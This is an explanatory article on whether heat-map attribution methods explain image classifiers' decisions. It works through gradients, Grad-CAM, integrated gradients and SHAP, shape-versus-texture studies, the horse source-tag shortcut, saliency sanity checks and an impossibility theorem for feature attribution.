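# Explaining why a deep network decides: locating the evidence in the input versus explaining the mechanism

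## What does a network compute when it decides?

A deep neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. The constants in those steps, called weights, are learned from examples rather than chosen by a programmer. An image classifier is a network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "car" or "cat". Its developers can print every weight and replay every multiplication, but they usually cannot tell why it labeled a particular photograph "car" rather than "cat".

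Interpretability is the branch of research that tries to close this gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to work in the 1980s on how networks spread a concept over several units. It dates the modern phase to about 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus made pictures of what the internal parts of an early deep image classifier had learned. Many current methods produce a heat map, a picture that scores each region of the input by its influence on the output. A heat map shows where the evidence was, but not what the network computed from it or why one class scored higher than a close second. Following the arithmetic from the pixels to the label helps show how locating the evidence can differ from explaining the decision.

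### From pixels to class scores

*Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), starts with an image 32 pixels high and 32 wide, with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. For each class, the simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. This amounts to comparing the whole image with one template per class, so a car shifted a few pixels to the left may no longer match its template.

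The first layer of a convolutional network holds filters, each a small grid of weights. A filter that spans 5 by 5 pixels and three colours has 75 weights. The network places the filter on one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds the products and a constant, the bias, to get one number. It then moves the filter by a pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. This operation is called convolution, though strictly it is cross-correlation, the term used in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). A window 5 pixels wide fits into a 32-pixel row at 28 positions, so for a 32-by-32 image the output is a 28-by-28 grid of numbers, called the filter's feature map or channel. Every position uses the same weights, so when a pattern shifts in the image, the response in the map shifts with it but is otherwise the same.

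A 3 by 3 filter for a greyscale image might have weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right. On a patch that is black (0) in the left column and white (1) in the other two, the weighted sum of the pixels is 3. The sum is 0 on a uniform patch and −3 on a patch that runs from white on the left to black on the right. High values in the filter's feature map therefore mark vertical edges with the lighter side on the right.

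The ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows the convolution and replaces every negative number with zero. The −3 becomes 0, so the map no longer distinguishes a white-to-black edge from an even patch. Without a step like this, a hundred layers could do no more than the single template, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

Pooling then shrinks the map, usually by keeping only the largest number in each 2-by-2 block. In an example from the slides, the top two rows of a small map are 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5, 6, 7, 8, and pooling reduces them to 6 and 8. Pooling preserves the strongest response in each block but discards its exact position.

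Later layers apply the same steps to the feature maps of the layer before. If the first layer has six filters, each filter in the second is six maps deep, and each of its outputs depends on a wider area of the original image. Li and colleagues calculate that L layers of filters of width K cover a width of 1 + L(K − 1) pixels, so two layers of width 5 cover 9, and pooling widens this area faster. A channel deep in the network can therefore combine many small patterns over a large area. In a favourable case, its value is high wherever the image contains, for instance, a wheel. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally in this way.

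The last layer is the simple classifier again, applied to features instead of pixels. For each class, it multiplies every feature value by a weight and adds the results. The total is the class's raw score, called its logit, and the network's decision is simply the class with the highest logit.

Vision transformers have overtaken convolutional networks in most image tasks since 2021. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the design. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and moves information between patches through attention heads, which compute weighted averages over all the patches. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, so the final state is the starting values plus the contributions of all the layers.

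In symbols, with $h_0$ for the starting values and $L$ for the number of layers,

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (\text{attention output}_k + \text{MLP output}_k),$$

where the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that each layer applies to every patch separately. The last layer is a weighted sum, so a class's logit splits into shares as well, one for each term, if one sets aside a rescaling step that transformers also contain. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this property on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and divided its output by layer, by attention head and by image patch.

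The shares count only what a part adds directly to the final sum. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct shares of all the MLPs in one version of CLIP with their averages, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell only from 75.25 to 74.12 per cent. This small drop does not show that the MLPs do little, because the later attention layers still received the true MLP outputs and could build on them.

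### The boundary between two classes

Let $z_a$ and $z_b$ be the logits of classes a and b. The logit difference, $z_a - z_b$, is positive when a scores higher than b and negative when it scores lower. The decision boundary between the two classes is the set of inputs where the difference is zero, although the tie has no effect on the label if a third class scores higher than both. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary as the set of inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can switch the label from one class to the other. For ordinary networks, whose scores vary continuously, the two definitions give the same inputs, except in unusual cases where the two scores become equal without crossing.

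Seen from the last layer, the boundary is simple. If $h$ is the list of feature values and each class has its weights $w$ and a bias $c$, then

$$z_a - z_b = (w_a - w_b)\cdot h + (c_a - c_b).$$

Setting this to zero gives a straight line when there are two features, a plane when there are three, and a hyperplane when there are more.

Suppose a network has only two features in its last layer, "wheel" and "window", and a photograph of a car gives wheel = 3 and window = 2. The car class has weights of 1 for wheel and 0.5 for window. The cat class has weights of 0.2 and 1.5, perhaps because many cats in the training pictures sat on windowsills. Neither class has a bias term.

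| | From wheel (3) | From window (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car logit | 1 × 3 = 3.0 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Cat logit | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Car minus cat | +2.4 | −2.0 | +0.4 |

The car logit is 0.4 higher than the cat logit. Softmax, the standard formula for turning logits into probabilities, gives car about 60 per cent and cat about 40. Lowering wheel from 3 to 2.5 makes both logits 3.5, which puts the input exactly on the boundary. Raising window from 2 to 2.4 also reaches the boundary, but the shortest way there combines both changes. The boundary is the line on which window equals 0.8 times wheel.

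In this sum, the window adds 1.0 to the car's score, so it counts as evidence for "car". But it also adds 3.0 to the cat's score, so it favors "cat" over "car" by 2.0, which is why the car's score is only slightly higher than the cat's.

The boundary is flat in feature space, but its shape in pixel space depends on the earlier layers, which compute the wheel and window features. A single pooling step is enough to bend it. Suppose the network computes one wheel score for the left half of the picture and one for the right half, and keeps the larger. With window held at 2, an image is on the boundary when the larger score is 2.5. On a chart with the left score on one axis and the right score on the other, those points form two straight segments that meet at a right angle. Trained networks contain many such steps, and researchers have had to measure the shape of the resulting boundary.

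Distance changes in the same way. Lowering the wheel score by 0.5 might require a hand held over half the wheel or a faint change to a few pixels, and the last layer's weights don't determine which. Those weights are also a tiny part of the network. The smallest standard model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 86 million parameters and ends in 768 feature values. With 1,000 classes, the flat cuts use 768,000 weights, about one per cent of the total, and the remaining parameters determine what the features are.

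### Which parts mattered, and what the network made of them

We can ask two questions about the photograph of the car. The first, about localisation, is which parts of the input mattered. The second, about mechanism, is what the network computed from those parts that made "car" score higher than "cat".

Researchers usually ask both questions about a network that has already been trained. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, use the term post hoc for understanding a trained model as it stands, as opposed to building a more legible one from the start. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reserves the term for methods that explain single predictions and treats mechanistic work as a separate category. Most mechanistic work is also post hoc in the plain sense of being applied after training without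 changing how the network was built.

Montavon and colleagues defined an explanation as the collection of input features that contributed to a decision, and gave a heat map as an example. They wrote that they sought a "functional" understanding, without trying to elucidate the network's inner workings. Nearly a decade later, Barez and colleagues made the same distinction, writing that methods that attribute a decision to parts of the input identify which inputs matter, but not the computations that link them to the output.

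For the photograph, a correct answer to the localisation question is a heat map with a bright patch over the wheel and a fainter one over the glass, in proportion to their shares of the car logit, 3.0 and 1.0. If only the cat's weight for window changes, from 1.5 to 1.8, the cat logit rises to 4.2 and the network labels the photograph "cat". The heat map for the car logit stays the same, because nothing that feeds the car logit has changed.

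A defender of heat maps can fairly reply that this was the wrong quantity to map. A map of the logit difference would have given the wheel +2.4 and the glass −2.0 before the change, and +2.4 and −2.6 after it, so it would have shown the flip. But no such map shows what the feature means. The example called it "wheel", but in a real network it is a numbered channel with the value 3, and the map shows only that the value came from the pixels around the wheel. The channel might have high values only for wheels, or for any dark ring. Two networks that differ in this respect could produce the same heat map for this photograph and then disagree about a plate with a dark rim. Heat maps also do not show how an object's size or shape affects the output, as Gandelsman and colleagues point out.

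An account of the mechanism would read more like a description of a machine. For example, early filters produce high values at short arcs. A later filter adds up arcs that lie on a common circle, which gives 3 here, and another adds up bright areas with straight borders, which gives 2. Each unit of the first value adds 0.8 more to the score for "car" than to the score for "cat", and each unit of the second adds 1.0 less. Since 0.8 × 3 is more than 2, the label is "car". This account also makes predictions about other pictures. Covering enough of the wheel to bring its value below 2.5 should change the label to "cat", and a picture of a hoop beside a window, with the same two values as the original, should be labelled "car". If either prediction fails, the account is wrong. It is harder to say how complete an account must be to count as an explanation.

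Experiments inside a network can also locate the parts that affect a decision without explaining what those parts compute. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) studied a vision transformer that classifies sounds from spectrograms, pictures of a sound's pitch over time. They ran it on a recording of rain, which it labelled correctly, then replaced the output of its first-layer MLP with that MLP's output for a vacuum cleaner. The vacuum-cleaner logit rose from 0.002 to 7.753, overtaking the logit for rain and changing the label. The same swap in the second or third layer also changed the label. This is stronger evidence than a heat map gives, because the experimenters changed an internal part and saw the decision change. The swaps show that these early outputs carry enough information to change "rain" to "vacuum cleaner", but not what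 that information is. The result would have been the same whether the outputs encoded the steady hum of a motor or just the overall spread of pitches.

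## What does a heat map say about a decision?

The scores in a heat map come from comparing the network's output for an image with its output for an altered version, which might be slightly brighter at one pixel, partly covered, or faded to black. Each method makes a different comparison, so a bright patch means something different in each method's map.

### What the main methods compute

The smallest alteration is a tiny change to one pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, measured its effect with the gradient, the derivative of a class's logit with respect to every pixel. Close to a given image $x_0$, the logit of class c behaves almost like a weighted sum,

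$$z_c(x) \approx w\cdot x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0},$$

and one backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the pixels, yields all the weights at once. For a colour picture, Simonyan and colleagues gave each pixel the largest absolute weight among its three colour values. The question behind the map is "If this pixel changed very slightly, how fast would the class's score move?" The map does not show in which direction, because the absolute value removes the sign. A common variant keeps the sign and multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. For a plain weighted sum this gives each input's exact share, like the 3.0 for wheel and 1.0 for window in the car logit.

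A gradient can miss an input's contribution when the output has stopped changing with that input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

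Occlusion makes a large change instead. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The score of a region R is

$$p_c(x) - p_c(x \text{ with } R \text{ grey}),$$

which answers the question "How far would the probability fall if this region were grey?" In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the label to "tennis ball", so the experiment also revealed which class was next in line. In a photograph of a car, the most active channel of the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response inside the network is therefore a poor guide to what influences the result. Occlusion has a weakness of its own, because a grey square is not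 the absence of a wheel but a new object with four sharp edges. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may fall after such a change simply because training included no pictures like it.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, followed the gradient back only as far as the last convolutional layer, whose channels still have a position for each part of the picture. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of channel k at row i and column j, and Z the number of positions. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel to get one weight per channel, adds up the channels with those weights, and replaces negative totals with zero:

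$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Suppose two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.25. Where their values are 4 and 2, the map shows 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. Where they are 1 and 6, the total is −1, so the map shows 0.

Grad-CAM estimates how far a class's score would fall if every channel were zero at a given position, assuming the score is a weighted sum of the channels with the weights Grad-CAM assigns. The estimate is exact for networks that average each channel over the whole picture and pass the averages straight to the last layer, because their scores are such a sum. For other networks, it is an approximation.

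The map is also coarse, 14 by 14 for the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and the final ReLU discards the evidence against the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, their map for "tiger cat" covered the cat, but they wrote that it left unclear why the network chose that kind of cat. Multiplying the map by a finer gradient-based one brought out the stripes and pointed ears. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later variant, Finer-CAM, which comes closer to explaining the decision by mapping what makes one class score higher than a similar one.

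Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, avoids the problem of the flat gradient by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline image x′, usually black, and leads in a straight line to the actual image x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the path are enough. Each pixel's score measures how much of the total change in output comes through that pixel as the picture fades in from the baseline. The scores of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the example with one input, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average slope is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change. The choice of baseline strongly affects the scores. With a black baseline, any pixel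 that is black in the photograph scores exactly zero, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, even if the network's output depends heavily on that pixel.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) need only the network's outputs, and on images they usually score patches instead of pixels. LIME hides random sets of patches, records the output each time, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with versions closer to the original counting for more. A patch's weight is how much the output typically rises across these versions when the patch is visible. SHAP starts with every patch absent and adds them back one at a time. A patch's score is the change in output when it appears, averaged over all the orders in which the patches could appear. Both methods need a stand-in for a missing patch. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026)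 distinguishes several for SHAP, including one fixed reference image, draws from a reference distribution, and draws that fit the patches still visible. The last two generally give the same scores only if the patches are statistically independent, which neighbouring patches of a photograph are not.

Even methods that share a baseline can divide the credit differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, while averaging over the orders in which the inputs can be added gives each input a half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Methods that measure different things would disagree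 even if each were perfectly accurate.

### Two networks with the same heat map

Two tiny networks show how much a correct heat map can leave open. Each takes a picture of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and its decision is "yes" when the output is above 0.5:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

If each pixel is either off (0) or on (1), there are four possible pictures.

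| x₁, x₂ | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

A computes whether both pixels are on, and B computes whether both pixels are equal. At the input (1, 1), both output 1, meaning "yes", and we can use each method to explain these decisions.

At that input, x₁ + x₂ − 1 equals 1, so the first ReLU outputs 1 and its gradient is 1 for each pixel. B's extra term is ReLU(−1), which stays at 0 under any small change and so adds nothing to the gradient. Multiplying the gradient by the input leaves it unchanged because both pixels are 1. For occlusion, we set one pixel to 0, which lowers the sum of the pixels to 1. Every ReLU in both networks then gives 0, so the output falls from 1 to 0.

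Integrated gradients from (0, 0) follows a path through the points (t, t), where x₁ + x₂ − 1 equals 2t − 1. In A the gradient is 0 while t is below one half and 1 afterwards, so each pixel scores 0.5. In B the gradient is −1 on the first half of the path, where the extra term is active, and +1 on the second half, so the two halves cancel and each pixel scores 0.

| Scores for x₁ and x₂ at (1, 1) | A | B |
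|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Occlusion of one pixel | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Integrated gradients does separate the networks, but its map for B is blank. The zeros are correct, because the method divides up the change in output between the baseline and the input, and B's output is 1 at both. Switching off either pixel still turns "yes" into "no", though a reader would naturally take a blank map to mean that neither pixel matters. SHAP gives the same scores here if a missing pixel counts as 0. In B, whichever pixel appears first lowers the output by 1 and the other raises it by 1, so each pixel's average is zero. With (0, 1) as the baseline, integrated gradients gives (1, 0) for both networks and no longer separates them.

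We can work out each network's decision for every input, including greys, from its weights and biases. A has one hidden unit, with a weight of 1 from each pixel and a bias of −1. B has the same unit and a second one, with a weight of −1 from each pixel and a bias of +1. Both networks output "yes" when x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5, but B also outputs "yes" when it is below 0.5, so B has a second decision boundary parallel to the first. B's second unit outputs zero at and around (1, 1), which is why small changes there could not reveal it.

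More testing would also have distinguished A from B, because switching off both pixels takes A's output to 0 and leaves B's at 1. With two pixels, anyone can try all four pictures. But a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, each on or off, has 2 to the power of 1,024 versions, a number with 309 digits. An experimenter can try only a few of them, and can use the weights to choose which.

Some attribution methods exclude the mechanism on purpose. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same scores, however differently they work inside. They call this implementation invariance. For example, a network could produce B's output by taking the larger of x₁ + x₂ − 1 and 1 − x₁ − x₂ instead of adding two ReLUs, and its heat maps would still have to match B's. The rule is sensible for dividing credit among inputs, but the scores cannot depend on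 how the network does the computation.

### Shape and texture in the same pixels

Real image classifiers can differ in the same way. A cat's shape and its fur occupy the same part of a photograph, so a heat map that is bright over the cat is consistent with a network that relies on either one. Both cues are present and both favour "cat", much as both pixels were on at (1, 1).

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the cues of shape and texture. They took 160 photographs of objects from 16 categories and 48 pictures of textures, and kept only pictures that four standard convolutional networks all labelled correctly. They then used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. People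 saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The networks received the same images.

Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that researchers often use as a reference, did so 22.1 per cent of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent. ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a 63.9 per cent probability of being an "Indian elephant".

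Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same architecture on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the surface of a randomly chosen painting. Its share of shape answers rose to 81 per cent. On ordinary photographs, this network had the correct class among its top five answers 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for the original. The two versions of ResNet-50 are a realistic counterpart to A and B, since they share an architecture and agree on many photographs of cats. A map centred on the cat would suit either network on those photographs, but the two would often disagree about a cat with elephant skin.

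Larger and differently trained networks have since narrowed the gap with people on this test. The vision transformer in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) chose the shape 87 per cent of the time, according to *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023). The best version of CLIP in that comparison reached 46.4 per cent. Standard networks have changed less. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that ordinary vision encoders still mostly followed texture on small images with conflicting cues, and that adding language to the training moved them towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also reports a texture bias in traditional convolutional networks, and a much stronger shape bias in generative models, which learn to model images as well as label them.

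Other researchers now doubt the test because texture fills the background of the repainted images and so takes up more space than the shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background raised the shape scores of standard networks about as much as training on repainted images did.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also object to the score in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. They built a new test from 6,000 images, with cleaner pictures of shapes and textures on their own, and measured how high the network ranked the correct class among all its outputs. The texture preference of a standard ResNet-50 was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new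 one, which is close to no preference. Versions of CLIP and of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels, preferred shape. But the new test measures how well a network recognises each cue on its own, while the old one measures which cue it follows when two cues conflict, so both tests could be right.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, used ordinary photographs without conflicting cues. They suppressed one property at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into tiles and shuffled them, using a 3-by-3 grid to break up the overall outline and a 6-by-6 grid to break up local parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage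 of accuracy on the originals.

| | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

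Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture, and that better training reduces this reliance. But their treatments were not equally strong. By their own measurements, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. This imbalance may explain part of the difference between 27.6 and 79.5. The results for CLIP are easier to interpret because CLIP stays close to people under every treatment.

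All of this evidence came from changing the images to separate the cues. A heat map centred on the cat would be consistent with every row of the table.

### The horse classifier and the source tag

The location of the evidence is much more informative when the highlighted pixels should have no bearing on the label. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied a deep network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patterns. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses accurately.

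Lapuschkin and colleagues made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the class's score backwards through the model, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it, until every pixel has a share and the shares add up to the score. On some horse photographs, the deep network's map was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map was brightest in the lower left corner, which contained a small source tag. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection had such a tag.

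The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, which greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" but hardly affected the deep network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's label from "car" to "horse".

Here it was enough to know where the evidence lay, because nothing the classifier could reasonably compute from a source tag would be evidence of a horse, whether it used the letters, their contrast or their straight strokes. The tag was also well away from the horse, so the map could separate the two, and an editor could remove one without altering the other to test whether the classifier relied on the tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that a single test image can reveal a fault of this kind, whereas accuracy on the test set would never expose it, because the test photographs had the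 same tags.

Deep networks can have this problem too. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a network called VGG-16, trained on the same collection, whose map for a horse photograph also gave the tag high relevance. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a deep network to tell the horse pictures from other photographs, and its maps highlighted the tags along with bars, grids and fences.

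Lapuschkin and colleagues' own deep network had a different fault. They had padded the photographs to make them square, and the network used the padding at the borders to recognise aeroplanes, whose pictures mostly have plain blue sky at the edges. People who inspected heat maps for all 20 classes missed this. It emerged only when an algorithm grouped maps with similar patterns. Changing the style of padding then strongly affected the network's output.

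A heat map helps much less when the region it highlights is plausible. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows a bowl of ramen that VGG-16 correctly labels "soup bowl". SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks. Grad-CAM highlights the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The chapter concludes that "we just do not know" what the network relied on. It may have used the eggs together with the chopsticks, or the shape of the bowl together with some of the food.

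In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) similarly found that, in realistic tasks, heat maps were enough for people to spot models' biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones. Fel explored two possible explanations: that the models reason too differently from people, and that showing only where the evidence is reveals too little.

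## Do heat maps track what the network computes?

A heat map may look sensible because it reflects the photograph rather than what the network computes. Several groups have tested for this by damaging the network, proving what can be inferred from a score, and asking people to use the maps.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map meant to help find faults in a network should change when the network does. They took Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back towards the input. After each step they made a new map of the same photograph and compared it with the original map. They also randomised single layers, and repeated the test on small networks that classified handwritten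 digits and pictures of clothing.

In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of them. This network had memorised its training set and did no better than guessing on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. This variant of the gradient gives cleaner pictures by setting negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also failed. The stripes and pointed ears in the "tiger cat" map came from this multiplication, so they may have reflected the photograph more than the network.

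In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomisation, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. The rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the pixel values, so a white digit on a black background shows up in the map of any network.

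Edges survive for a related reason. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform patch and changes at an edge, so even a random filter produces a map that traces edges. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to those from guided backpropagation. Someone who sees the outline of the bird in a map may well conclude that the network relied on the bird, but the outline alone doesn't show that.

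Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of pictures determines the result. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map for the trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight it, and their similarity isn't evidence against the method. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they erased the lower half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's guided maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of a random network highlighted both pictures.

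So guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. But the evidence is a set of example maps, and it doesn't help with an ordinary photograph of a single centred object, for which a random network would give nearly the same map. Yona and Greenfeld concluded more generally that the test may be too weak, since both methods they tried passed the revised version.

A second objection came from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had developed layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods that score badly on the test. They showed that a map of pure noise scores almost perfectly, because the noise after randomisation has nothing in common with the noise before it. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which inflates their scores.

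They also argued that randomising the upper layers should not completely change a good map, because the lower layers stay intact and whatever they ignore cannot affect the output. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential under random weights. If one of two equal-sized groups of units is at least ten times as active as the other, their formula gives a chance of at most about 3 per cent that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, the logits before and after randomising one layer were still clearly correlated.

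Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. The patches chosen by guided backpropagation and relevance propagation mattered more to the prediction than those chosen by the gradient or integrated gradients. Randomisation tests rank the methods in nearly the opposite order. The researchers concede that blurred patches are unnatural inputs, so their ranking isn't final either. They recommend using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail test. Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still give its user no useful information.

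### What a score implies about a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two common ways of reading scores are unreliable for a large family of methods: a high score need not mean that changing the feature would change the output, and a score of zero need not mean that the network ignores the feature.

The family consists of methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

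With a single feature, completeness alone determines the score, which must equal f(x) − f(x′). The table shows this score for four small networks, with baseline x′ = 0 and input x = 2.

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Output at 2.1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − 3 ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |

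The first three networks have the same score, but a small increase in x raises the output of one, leaves another unchanged and lowers the third. The first and last behave identically near the input but have different scores. The score depends on the output at the baseline, which may be far from the input, and a flexible network's output can vary in any way between the two. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a network may depend on only one of them, and that feature must then get the same score as in the one-feature case.

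The theorem turns this into a statement about guessing. Choose an image, a feature, a small range around the feature's value, and two ways the output might respond over that range, such as rising and staying flat. A user sees only the score and must say which response the network has. Let specificity be the user's lowest chance of being right over all networks of the first kind, and sensitivity the lowest chance over all networks of the second. Then

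$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than a coin toss. The result requires a class of models rich enough to include networks whose outputs can vary freely outside the chosen range. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. Purely linear models don't, and their scores are reliable.

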